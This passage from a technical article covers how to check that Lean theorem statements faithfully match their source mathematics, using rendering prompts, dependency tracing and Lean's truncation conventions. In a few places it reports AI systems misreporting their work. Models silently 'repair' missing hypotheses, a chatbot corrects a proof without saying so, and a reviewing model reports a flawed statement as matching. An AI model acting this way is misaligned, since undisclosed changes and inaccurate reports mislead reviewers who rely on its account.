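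Copying the symbols is also not enough. A translator that turns `10 - x` into "10 − x" is being literal but still hides the truncation. The prompt has to include an explicit question about such conventions.

Mei and Douglas combine the two styles. Their translator first writes the statement as a sentence, then lists the variables with their types, the constraints, and the meaning of each symbol. For an identity about the gamma function, the sentence restricts z to non-integer complex numbers, and the list of constraints repeats the condition as z ≠ m for every integer m. If the sentence and the lists disagree, the rendering contains an error.

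Amster and colleagues tell their translator to leave out structure that doesn't affect the meaning, such as a double negation or a condition that is always true. Equivalent statements should then get the same rendering, so the judge is less likely to flag a harmless difference in form. This suits their benchmark, where a third of the cases are equivalent rewrites, but it is riskier when reviewing a single important theorem. For example, the hypothesis n ≥ 0 is always true for a natural number n, but its presence suggests that the author believed n was an integer. If the translator drops the hypothesis, the rendering no longer contains this clue.

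For a careful review, a prompt along these lines would get the benefits of both styles:

```text
Explain this Lean declaration to a mathematician who does not know Lean.
1. List every variable with its type.
2. List every hypothesis, even if it looks redundant.
3. Give the conclusion, with the quantifiers in the order of the code.
4. Point out any operation or type that differs from ordinary usage,
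   such as truncated subtraction, division by zero, or whether 0 is included.
5. Restate the whole claim in one or two sentences of textbook prose.
Do not correct the claim, even if it looks false or trivial.
```

### How language models misreport code

Jana and colleagues find that informalization fails mostly by omission or by "paraphrase drift", where the wording moves gradually away from the original meaning. Miller and Massot (2023), in *Informalizing formalized mathematics using the Lean theorem prover*, give an example of omission in which ChatGPT's English version of a theorem never mentions a family of sets called t. Drift can be a small change, such as writing "less than" for "at most". Current models make fewer such mistakes, but Miller (2025), in *From Lean to Natural Language and Back*, points out that better training and prompting only make these errors less likely.

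A model may also repair the statement as it translates. Its training data probably contains many correct versions of a standard theorem, so it may supply a hypothesis that the formal statement is missing. The rendering is then correct mathematics, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the error. Repairs are more dangerous than random errors because they make the rendering agree with the source exactly where the formal statement does not.

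An English translation can be ambiguous even when the translator understands the code. Ranta asked people how they read "every number is not even". Some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that no number is. A translator can write this sentence with the first meaning in mind, and a judge can read it with the second. Phrases such as "it is not the case that every number is even" are clumsier but unambiguous.

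### Rule-based translation

A rule-based system translates code into English by fixed rules, so it can't guess what the author meant. Miller and Massot's prototype for Lean goes through a theorem's variables and hypotheses one at a time and determines which object each one describes. For a theorem with a function f from X to Y and a hypothesis `Injective f`, the program first creates an entry for f with the noun "function". It then links the hypothesis to f and adds the adjective "injective" to that entry. A template with slots for the name, article, adjectives and noun produces "Let f : X → Y be an injective function." The program also merges neighboring introductions where it can.

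Ranta's system, Informath, works for several proof assistants. One of its examples, with standard symbols, is:

```lean
axiom prop110 (a c : Int) (x : odd a ∧ odd c) :
    ∀ b : Int, even (a * b + b * c)
```

The translation takes five steps:

1. A converter puts the statement into Dedukti, a very small logical language that serves as a common format. The hypothesis becomes `and (odd a) (odd c)`.
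2. A *symbol table* supplies an English or symbolic pattern for each constant. For `odd` the pattern is "X is odd", and for `and` it is "A and B".
3. The program fills in the patterns from the inside out. It gets "a is odd" and "c is odd", and joins them with "and".
4. A further rule merges sentences that share an adjective, which gives "a and c are odd". The grammar supplies "are".
5. The typed variables become "Let a and c be integers", the hypothesis gets the words "Assume that", and the conclusion becomes "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b".

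Informath can often produce thousands of wordings for one statement. It ranks them by length, complexity and ambiguity, among other things.

Each phrase in the result comes from an identifiable part of the code. If the symbol table has the wrong pattern for a constant, the rendering of every statement that uses that constant will be wrong too, but an expert can check the table once and correct it. An expert has no comparable way to check everything a language model might write.

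The rules can still leave out something that a reviewer needs. Equality in Dedukti has three arguments, the type and the two things being compared, and Ranta's pattern prints only the last two. If the pattern for subtraction is just a minus sign, the output will hide truncation. Miller and Massot aim for output that is "not wrong", a standard under which omissions and ambiguities are bugs but are admissible. This is a sensible compromise for a reader who wants to follow a proof, but a reviewer may need to see the hypothesis that was omitted.

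Coverage is the larger obstacle. Miller and Massot write their rules by hand, mostly for topology, and had not released the program as of the 2025 talk. Informath can in principle express anything in Dedukti, and its English lexicon has about 4,000 words, but each new area of mathematics needs its own symbol table. Automatic conversion from Lean often makes the code much larger and the English less fluent. In one test on a textbook written in Agda, another proof assistant, Ranta converted the code by hand because the automatic version was too complicated. Informath does not yet support Isabelle.

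For most research mathematics, then, a language model is the only practical translator at present. Ranta and Miller both suggest combining the two approaches by letting a language model make stylistic choices within a rule-based system. If the rules produce several accurate wordings and the model only picks the most readable, it cannot introduce a mathematical error.

### Testing a rendering before using it

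The easiest test is to have an unrelated model produce a second blind rendering. If the two renderings disagree about a type, a hypothesis or the order of quantifiers, someone should look at that part of the code. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have ignored the same convention. The test is cheap and quick, since Mei and Douglas spent about 6.5 cents and half a minute per statement on a rendering and a judge's verdict.

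Changing the variable names for the second attempt is worthwhile. Mei and Douglas ran their check on 40 theorems and on copies that differed only in the names of bound variables. The check flagged 9 of the originals and 12 of the copies, so at least three verdicts changed even though the mathematics had not. The judge may have caused some of this variation, but a rendering that changes with the variable names should be examined more closely.

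Another test is to translate the rendering back into Lean, using a model that has not seen the original code, and try to prove the two formal statements equivalent. If the rendering left out a hypothesis, the new statement will probably lack it too, and the proof should fail. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a similar loop that starts from an English text. When the two formal versions disagree, a model examines all four texts to find which translation went wrong. The paper treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

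Any two true theorems are logically equivalent, so a strong prover can establish the equivalence by proving each theorem separately, even if they are unrelated. A proof of equivalence should therefore be limited to simple steps that turn one statement into the other. Amster and colleagues use a fixed list of tactics to check that a rewritten Lean statement has kept its meaning.

The second problem is that the round trip can preserve a convention that the rendering never mentions. Translating the textbook rendering above, "The largest value of x(10 − x) for a natural number x is 25", back into Lean could easily reproduce the original code, including its truncated subtraction. The test would pass, but a human reader of the rendering would still not know about the truncation.

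A clause-by-clause check is slower but tests the rendering directly. A person or model given the code and the rendering, but not the source, matches every variable, hypothesis and part of the conclusion in the code to a phrase in the English. If part of the code has no matching phrase, the rendering has omitted it, and any phrase that matches nothing in the code is an addition. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) makes a similar two-way comparison for assertions in programs, instead of asking only whether two texts are equivalent. It also warns that round-trip translation does not always reliably show whether the original translation was correct.

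The checker needs a list of the proof assistant's conventions. Without one, it will accept "10 − x" as a rendering of `10 - x` even when the subtraction is on natural numbers and so stops at zero. The checker has not seen the source either, so the translator can use its corrections without the source influencing the new rendering.

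## Deciding which definitions the rendering must unfold

OpenAI's October 2026 release includes a result about hyperbolic groups whose Lean statement, apart from a technical annotation, is one line:

```lean
theorem main : MainStatement
```

From this line alone, a translator can write only that `MainStatement` is true, which a reviewer cannot compare with anything in the paper. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, followed the name back to its definition. The paper claims that there is a finite, connected, two-dimensional simplicial complex with certain properties. A simplicial complex is a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and a two-dimensional one has nothing larger than triangles. `MainStatement` claims that a suitable `FiniteComplex` exists, and the project defines that term as follows:

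```lean
structure FiniteComplex where
  n : ℕ
  complex : AbstractSimplicialComplex (Fin n)
```

The n is the number of available vertices, though it could be mistaken for the dimension. Neither this definition nor any other condition in `MainStatement` excludes higher-dimensional pieces, so the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes on the project. But when Shen and colleagues had OpenAI's Astra model review the whole project, the model focused on details of the proof and reported that the statement matched.

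The main theorem's file imports, directly or indirectly, 4,550 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) from 417 files. A reader needs 24 of those declarations to know what the theorem states.

### Following the statement and not the proof

Every definition or theorem in Lean has a *type* and a *value*. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type is its signature, such as "takes a natural number and returns a proposition", and its value is its body. Here is an invented example:

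```lean
def cutoff : ℕ := 7

def IsSmall (n : ℕ) : Prop := n < cutoff

theorem five_lt_six : 5 < 6 := by norm_num

theorem five_is_small : IsSmall 5 := by
  unfold IsSmall cutoff
  exact lt_trans five_lt_six (by norm_num)
```

A rendering of the last theorem that only repeats names would read "5 is small". To find out what that means, a reviewer has to read the definitions of `IsSmall` and then `cutoff`. Changing the 7 to 700 would weaken the claim without changing the theorem's line. The reviewer can ignore `five_lt_six`, because only the proof uses it and the kernel has checked the proof.

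Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, automate this kind of search. Lean Atlas is a tool that displays a Lean project's dependencies as a graph in a web browser. Its algorithm, Lean Compass, selects the declarations that a reviewer should read:

1. Start a list with the theorem or theorems under review.
2. For each declaration on the list, add everything that its type mentions.
3. If the declaration is a definition, also add everything that its body mentions. If it is a theorem, skip its proof.
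4. Repeat until nothing new turns up, leaving out Lean's standard library and Mathlib.
5. Add all the project's axioms, since Lean accepts those without proof.

Some theorems are on the list because definitions use them. For instance, a definition may take an object that a theorem proves to exist, and the reader then learns the object's properties from the theorem's statement. Yanahama and Sannai argue that if every declaration on the list is correct, and the libraries are too, then the theorem under review means what its author intended.

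Searching the source text for names would miss some dependencies. `MainStatement` requires the complex to be a connected space, and connectedness depends on the topology. The line with this requirement doesn't mention a topology, because Lean finds it in an `instance` declaration elsewhere in the project. A badly chosen topology could make every complex connected, and a reviewer might never open the declaration that sets it. Lean Atlas and LeanTrace, a similar tool by Shen and colleagues, avoid this problem by reading the code after Lean has filled in what the author left implicit.

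Yanahama and Sannai tested Lean Compass on main theorems from six projects. The last column gives one theorem from each, with the number of project declarations it depends on in any way and the number that Lean Compass kept:

| Project | Subject | Average reduction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | Distribution of primes | over 99% | 309 → 1 |
| Carleson | Convergence of Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 → 5 |
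| Brownian Motion | Random processes | 94.4% | 227 → 14 |
| PhysLib | Theoretical physics | 69.0% | 196 → 94 |
| FLT | Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | 23 → 16 |
| XMSS | Digital signatures | 27.3% | 45 → 22 |

In the first example, only the theorem remains, because all the definitions in its statement come from the library. (The FLT project here is the one led by Buzzard, not Anthropic's.) The reduction is larger when more of the dependencies are lemmas for the proof rather than definitions.

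The percentage reductions are a poor guide to how much work is left. One theorem in the Carleson project goes from 885 declarations to 105 (88%), while one in the XMSS project goes from 9 to 8 (11%), yet the second is far easier to review. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how much time the tool saves.

OpenAI's release gives a better idea of the work typical AI-generated projects involve. For 201 main results, LeanTrace found a median of 17 project declarations behind the statement. The middle half of the results had between 7 and 38, and the largest had 1,041. A reviewer can read 17 declarations closely, but reading 1,041 that way would be a major task.

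### Where to stop

Definitions depend on other definitions, down to Lean's core logic, so a reviewer has to stop unfolding them somewhere. *TheoremGraph* (2026), which maps the dependencies in Lean projects, counts 351,000 declarations in Mathlib with 9.3 million links between them. Human experts have reviewed Mathlib's definitions, so a rendering can usually use "prime number" for `Nat.Prime` without unfolding it further.

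The rendering still has to include how a library definition departs from ordinary usage. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a text defines n as the least natural number with some property, and the Lean version uses Mathlib's `sInf`. If no number has the property, the n in the text does not exist, but `sInf` returns 0. An accurate rendering would be "the least natural number with the property, or 0 if there is none". A tool that stops unfolding at Mathlib definitions won't display the definition of `sInf`, so the translator has to know this convention or look it up.

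Deciding which other libraries deserve the same trust is harder. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announces an algebraic geometry library of about 16 million lines and invites researchers and AI agents to import its definitions. That a library compiles is no reason to stop unfolding at its definitions. Earlier in 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at one of these books. Meta reported formalizing 56% of its target statements, but the user could not find one without a fatal error.

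*Formal Conjectures* is an intermediate case, with 251 files of auxiliary definitions and lemmas not yet in Mathlib. Of 100 reviewed statements in the collection, 14 were still unfaithful, so a reviewer of an important theorem should unfold these definitions too.

Reviewers can extend the trusted part as they work. Lean Atlas lets them record their confidence in each declaration, so a team doesn't have to review the same definition for every theorem that uses it. This works only if the record shows which version of the definition they read.

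### Rendering the definitions that remain

The translator can write the content of two or three definitions into the theorem itself, but 24 would make the sentence unreadable, so a list works better. The list starts with definitions that use only library terms, continues with those that build on them, and ends with the theorem.

The names of a project's own definitions can mislead a translator as much as the name of a theorem. In the hyperbolic-group project, the body of the definition `Aspherical` requires all homotopy groups from the second upwards to be trivial, which is the usual meaning for a connected space. A translator who read only the name would also write "aspherical", so the word is evidence only if the translator derived it from the body. One way to ensure this is to replace the name with a neutral one such as `P1`, have the translator describe `P1`, and restore the name afterwards.

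Some details make sense only when the reader sees several entries together. Another definition in the project, `LinearDiskFilling`, limits the number of triangles needed to fill a closed path of edges. It computes the path's length as the number of listed vertices minus 1, using Lean's truncated subtraction. This would give the wrong length for an empty list, but the truncation is harmless here because the definition of `EdgePath` excludes empty lists.

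Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a website of AI-formalized research papers, sets each source statement beside its Lean version and lets readers click through to the definitions. The site warns that people still need to verify that the two statements agree.

These tools are for Lean, but the rule also works for Isabelle. A reviewer follows the constants in the statement to their definitions and includes the assumptions of any locale that contains the theorem.

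### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

For some theorems, even the shortened list is very long. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on over 10,000 lines because Mathlib lacks several of the concepts it needs, such as the cycle class map. Some of those lines are probably supporting lemmas that Lean Compass could remove. The definitions would still need close reading, particularly because the conjecture has no proof that could support them.

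The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, gives a better idea of the proportions. According to the theorem, each of them is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a member of one of sixteen families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines, which AI agents produced in 24 days.

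The theorem's statement is short. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) also states it briefly, in an earlier version of Lean. Nearly all the content is in the definitions of the groups on the list. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the file with Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them, roughly 2%, contain the definitions that matter. That is a tiny fraction of the proof, but it is still a lot to read. As of November 12, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

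A reviewer should look especially for any of these definitions that are too broad. If the definition of one family accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. Leaving out a group that belongs on the list would make the theorem false, and Axiom's proof is strong evidence that this hasn't happened.

A prose rendering is of limited help in checking definitions of the sporadic groups. In an online forum discussion about formalizing the classification (Buzzard and Carneiro, 2024), Buzzard expected these groups to be easy to define but much harder to prove anything about. Van Doorn defined many of them by a *presentation*, a list of generators and the equations they satisfy. A rendering can reproduce the equations exactly, but hardly any reader could tell from them which group they define, and one wrong exponent might produce a completely different group. The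 reviewer's best option is to compare the equations one by one with a published presentation. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups, which offers another point of comparison.

### Starting from the right theorem

Lean Compass and LeanTrace start from a selected theorem, and their output doesn't help if that theorem is the wrong one. This matters for the roughly 38 of 290 OpenAI results whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. A reviewer of the paper on Lech's conjecture could unfold every definition behind the main theorem in the Lean file and get a perfect rendering of Corollary 5.4. If the reviewer then searched the paper for a matching statement, they would find the corollary.

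To avoid this, the reviewer should list the claims in the paper's abstract and introduction, then find a Lean theorem for each. Yanahama and Sannai also note that their guarantee covers a whole project only if the selected theorems include everything the project claims to prove. OpenAI's notes on what each formalization covers are worth reading first, because OpenAI disclosed the missing dimension in the hyperbolic-group theorem there.

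Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the results while some of the formalizations were incomplete. On the same day as Buzzard's post, the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) said the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis was probably another example. The number of such cases may change, because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a procedure for revising the papers.

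Reviewers had checked few of the other statements by then. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Buzzard's November post says that still no one had done this systematically. The review by Shen and colleagues covers 201 results, but it is preliminary and mostly compares the Lean statements with descriptions in the files' own comments. A comment may describe what the code proves instead of what the paper claims, so a statement that matches its comment may still not be faithful to the paper.

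### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof. The published disagreement is about whether the Lean proof follows the written one, not about whether the Lean statement is faithful.

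The evidence on the statement is good. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem lists four alternatives, any of which would settle it, and OpenAI's theorem establishes two of them. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* report that the Lean statement was already in their collection and that OpenAI changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. OpenAI therefore did not write the statement to suit its proof.

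That does not fully settle the matter, because the collection has contained errors. Changes to imports or notation can also alter what a symbol refers to. A careful reviewer would render OpenAI's version, with the definitions it uses, and compare the result with the Clay Institute's text.

Bastounis and colleagues compare the written proof with the Lean proof. In one lemma of the written proof, controlling m derivatives of a function's inverse image under a certain operator requires m + 4 derivatives of the function. The closest Lean lemma requires m + 5, because its proof uses a different infinite series. The Lean version of an estimate involving the fluid's pressure also has an extra quantity in the bound and uses a different argument. They conclude that the Lean proof does not validate the written one, and their examples support this. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong,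 and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

A simple example shows how a written proof can be wrong while its Lean translation is right. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked a chatbot to turn this proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factorization without saying so and returned a valid proof.

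A mismatch of this kind may be an improvement. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record in its work on the simple groups. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues discuss one of these deviations, describing an issue in a published argument and the alternative route their proof takes.

A rendering of the main theorem's statement can test only whether that statement is faithful, because the translator never sees the proof. Lemmas are statements too, so rendering them can reveal some differences between the proofs. For example, a rendering of the Lean counterpart of the lemma with m + 4 derivatives would show m + 5. Lean Compass would normally leave this lemma out, since only the proof uses it, but a reviewer can add it to the theorems under review. The reviewer would still not see differences in the reasoning between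 lemmas.

Bastounis and colleagues object to going further and translating the whole Lean proof back into prose, because someone would then have to check both that the prose reports the Lean proof accurately and that its reasoning matches the original. The objection is sound, and for a proof of this size the checking would be an enormous job.

They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their example is a textbook that lists infinitely many polynomial equations, each with a parameter n. The textbook's author picks one, defines n as the least natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

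The identity is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if, for some n, the equation has no solution. Bastounis and colleagues show that for a suitable list of equations, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. So no one can build a translator that translates the passage whenever r exists and declines whenever it does not.

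This means no automatic translator can make the right choice every time, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular statement, and few theorems depend on a definition like this one. A reviewer also has an easier task than the translator in the argument, because comparing two texts does not require deciding whether r exists. If the Lean version uses `sInf`, an accurate rendering includes the phrase "or 0 if there is none", which the textbook lacks. The reviewer can then report that the two agree only if such an n exists, and ask the author to prove that it does or add it as a hypothesis.

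## Comparing the rendering with the source: worked examples

Once the rendering and its definitions are written out, a reviewer can compare two texts in ordinary mathematical language. An overall impression that they agree is weak evidence, because two statements can share almost every word and still make different claims. It is better to match them clause by clause and then check whether each statement implies the other.

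### Matching the clauses

The reviewer goes through the source statement and looks for the counterpart of each of these in the rendering:

1. Objects: every number, set and function in the source, with the same definition.
2. Domains: the values each variable can take, such as positive integers or real numbers.
3. Hypotheses: every condition, including those that the surrounding text imposes.
4. Quantifiers: "for all" and "there is", on the same variables and in the same order.
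5. Conclusion: every part of what the source asks for.

After checking the source for anything the rendering omits, the reviewer goes through the rendering in the same way to find anything it adds.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) prompts a judge to quote verbatim the source text that each formal statement expresses, or to write NONE, before giving a verdict. A person who does the same for each clause is less likely to skip one.

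The rendering can leave out a clause of the source without losing its meaning. The rater in *Sage* (2026), a system that writes and corrects Lean statements, distinguishes real omissions from conditions that a variable's type already covers. For example, a rendering that says "a natural number n" omits nothing from a source that says "an integer n ≥ 0".

A clause can also be present but in the wrong place. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing mathematical literature, gives its reviewing model a checklist of recurrent errors that includes moving part of the conclusion into the assumptions. Suppose the source claims that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers converges, and that its limit is its least upper bound. A formal version could assume that the sequence converges and conclude only that the limit is the least upper bound. Every phrase of the source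 would still have a counterpart, but convergence, the harder half of the theorem, would be assumed rather than proved.

One serious mismatch is enough to fail a statement, even if the rest agrees well. *FaithSieve* (2026) evaluates written proofs by formalizing their steps. Its checker scores several aspects of each formal statement, such as its objects and the direction of its implications, and accepts the statement only if the total score and the score for every critical aspect are high enough.

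### Asking which statement implies the other

The matching produces a list of differences, and the next step is to work out what they do to the claim. The rubric in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* turns this into two yes-or-no questions and a score:

| Does the rendering imply the source? | Does the source imply the rendering? | Score | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 (faithful) | The same claim in different words |
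| Yes | No | 2 (stronger) | A missing hypothesis, or a sharper conclusion |
| No | Yes | 1 (different) | An added hypothesis, or a missing part of the conclusion |
| No | No | 1 (different) | A different theorem |

People and models often misjudge whether adding a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger or weaker. It makes the theorem weaker, because the theorem then applies to fewer cases. The rubric was developed for an AI-generated formalization of J. C. Butcher's textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. The Lean version of the book's Theorem 514A is weaker than the original and scores 1, because it requires a bound on the size of a matrix that the textbook doesn't mention. Theorem 406C scores 2 because the Lean version is stronger, giving formulas for the constants where the textbook claims only that suitable ones exist.

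Changes of domain need more care because their effect depends on the quantifier. Replacing "all integers" with "all real numbers" makes a claim stronger, but replacing "there is an integer" with "there is a real number" makes it weaker.

The rubric has two exceptions. If a textbook assumes throughout a chapter that a function is Lipschitz (its values change at a bounded rate), a rendering that includes this condition has not added a hypothesis. If several Lean theorems together cover the cases of one textbook theorem, the judge should consider them jointly.

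This second exception is too generous in one respect, because it gives a score of 2 to a set of theorems that covers only some of the cases. Butcher's Theorem 550A covers n × n matrices for every n, but the agent proved seven theorems, for n = 1 to 7. The judge gave these a 1, which is the right score for a review, since no finite number of such theorems proves the general theorem.

Since any two theorems imply each other in formal logic, the rubric also requires the two statements to be similar in meaning. A practical rule is to count an implication only if proving it takes only a short, routine step, such as choosing a value for a variable or dropping part of the conclusion.

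For a definition, only a score of 3 is safe. A definition that is too narrow weakens every theorem that uses it as a hypothesis, and one that is too broad weakens every theorem that uses it in the conclusion. But some apparent mismatches just come from the habits of Lean authors. Butcher calls a matrix A power-bounded if there is a constant C such that ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ C for all n. The Lean definition, `PowerBounded M a`, takes the bound M as an extra argument. The judge treated M as an added hypothesis and failed the definition, but two of the paper's authors with Lean expertise considered it faithful, because a theorem can quantify over M, as in "there is an M such that `PowerBounded M a`". The reviewer should check that the theorems using the definition do this.

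Each of the five examples below has a literal rendering, which keeps the code's variables and quantifiers, and a fluent textbook rendering like one a model might write. The renderings are illustrations, not the output of a particular model.

### Goldbach with a subtraction

In Karazoupis's deliberately weakened Goldbach conjecture, only one clause is wrong. In Lean, it amounts to this:

```lean
theorem goldbach_residual (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (heven : Even n) :
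    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      p + q - n = 0 := by
  sorry
```

| Text | Statement |
|---|---|
| Source | Every even number n ≥ 6 is the sum of two odd primes. |
| Literal | For every even natural number n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q, neither equal to 2, such that p + q − n = 0. The subtraction stops at 0, so this equation holds whenever p + q is at most n. |
| Textbook | Every even number n ≥ 6 is the sum of two odd primes. |

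The objects, domains, hypotheses and quantifiers match, but the conclusions differ because the source requires p + q = n and the formal statement requires only p + q ≤ n. The source implies the formal statement, since two primes whose sum is n also have a sum of at most n. The reverse fails, so the score is 1. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formal statement for every n in its range. Karazoupis tested this pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it summed to n only for n = 6.

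The textbook rendering is word for word the same as the source, so comparing the two would show no difference. A literal rendering that only copied the formula would also hide the defect, which is visible only in the sentence about the subtraction. The same statement in Isabelle/HOL would have the same defect.

### Totalized operations

Truncated subtraction is one of many totalized operations. In Lean, a function returns a value for every input of its type, so library designers have to choose a value where ordinary mathematics has none. The choice is often convenient. For example, because a/0 is defined as 0, the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even when c is 0, so nobody has to prove that c is nonzero before using it.

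The following conventions mislead readers of theorem statements. The second is a rounding rule rather than a totalization, but it misleads in the same way.

| Expression in Lean with Mathlib | Value |
|---|---|
| 2 − 3, natural numbers | 0 |
| 1/2, natural numbers or integers | 0 |
| a/0, real numbers | 0 |
| Remainder of 7 divided by 0 | 7 |
| Square root of a negative real number | 0 |
| log 0 | 0 |
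| log(−5) | log 5 |
| arcsin 2 | π/2 |
| (−8)^(1/3), real numbers | 1 |

Even specialists can misremember these values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several of the conventions, but they give log x as 0 for every x ≤ 0 and arcsin x as 0 whenever |x| > 1. Mathlib defines log x as log |x| for negative x, and arcsin x as π/2 or −π/2 outside its usual domain. A reviewer should look up the definition instead of relying on memory or on a model.

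A convention can turn a true theorem into a false Lean statement. A problem in FormalMATH defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. N contains all of these and also 1, which comes from b = 2, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean statement uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. This makes N a proper subset of M, the reverse of what the theorem claims.

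Division causes similar errors. One problem asks for the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. The Lean version uses natural-number division, which rounds both quotients down, so the condition becomes 0 < ⌊n/9⌋ and the smallest solution is 9.

The last entry in the table explains the faulty cube root in miniF2F. The problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778, given that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. For negative r, Mathlib's power function takes the cube root of |r| and multiplies it by cos(π/3), which is 1/2. If r = −(3 + √5)³, then in Mathlib r^(1/3) is (3 + √5)/2 and its reciprocal is (3 − √5)/2. These add up to 3, so r satisfies the hypothesis, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative. Ospanov and colleagues offer three repairs: requiring r ≥ 0, defining the ordinary cube root, or excluding the unwanted negative solutions. A rendering that contains only "r^(1/3)" is literal, but it gives the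 reader no sign of the problem.

### A missing hypothesis that does no harm

ProofNet's version of the linear algebra exercise from Axler's textbook, number 3.8, omits the hypothesis that V is finite-dimensional. In current Lean syntax it is:

```lean
theorem exercise_3_8 {F V W : Type*} [Field F]
    [AddCommGroup V] [Module F V] [AddCommGroup W] [Module F W]
    (L : V →ₗ[F] W) :
    ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ LinearMap.ker L = ⊥ ∧
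      LinearMap.range L = LinearMap.range (L.domRestrict U) := by
  sorry
```

The arrow `→ₗ[F]` means a linear map, `⊓` is the intersection of two subspaces, `⊥` is the subspace that contains only 0, and `L.domRestrict U` is L restricted to U.

| Text | Statement |
|---|---|
| Source | Let V be finite-dimensional and let T be a linear map from V to W. Then V has a subspace U that meets the kernel of T only in 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. |
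| Literal | Let F be a field, let V and W be vector spaces over F, and let L be a linear map from V to W. Then there is a subspace U of V such that U ∩ ker L = {0} and the range of L equals the range of L restricted to U. |
| Textbook | Every linear map is injective on some subspace that it maps onto its whole range. |

Both renderings show the difference, since neither contains "finite-dimensional". A second difference, which is easier to miss, is that the Lean statement allows any field, while Axler's book deals only with real and complex vector spaces.

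The formal statement implies the source, because the reader can choose a finite-dimensional V over the real or complex numbers. The source does not imply the formal statement by any routine step, so the score is 2. The stronger claim is true as well, and the usual proof shows why:

1. Take a basis of the kernel of L and extend it to a basis of V. In infinite dimensions this step uses the axiom of choice.
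2. Let U be the span of the added vectors. It meets the kernel only in 0.
3. Write any vector v as k + u, with k in the kernel and u in U. Then L(v) = L(u), so L maps U onto its whole range.

So the omission is harmless here, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider the hypothesis essential. They also describe statements with missing hypotheses as weaker than the original and easier to prove, but removing a hypothesis generally makes a statement stronger and harder to prove.

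The same omission can make another theorem false. If V is finite-dimensional, every injective linear map from V to itself is surjective. Without the hypothesis, a counterexample is the map that sends a sequence (x₁, x₂, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …), which is injective but never produces a sequence that starts with 1. In both theorems, the comparison finds one missing phrase and the score is 2. The reviewer has to find a proof or a counterexample to tell whether the omission makes the theorem false, unless the kernel has already accepted a proof.

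*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* is inconsistent about this type of difference. Butcher's Theorem 523A assumes that certain matrices are positive semidefinite, and the Lean version proves the same identity without that assumption. The paper calls this a correct generalization, which should score 2 under its rubric. But it then says the judge was right to mark the statement as different.

### A minimal period that cannot exist

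An early version of CombiBench contained a problem from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It is about an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with some period. A finite nonempty word U is called ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. After definitions of `appears` and `ubiquitous`, the theorem was:

```lean
theorem imosl_2011_c6 (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ)
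    (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
    (hW : Function.Periodic W N)
    (hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N') :
    ∃ x : Fin n ↪ (Σ k, Fin k → Fin 2),
      (∀ i, (x i).1 ≠ 0) ∧ (∀ i, ubiquitous W (x i)) := by
  sorry
```

The two elements of `Fin 2` stand for the letters, and the last two lines before the proof express the claim that there are n different nonempty ubiquitous words.

| Text | Statement |
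|---|---|
| Source | If an infinite periodic word W has minimal period N > 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer, then at least n finite nonempty words are ubiquitous. |
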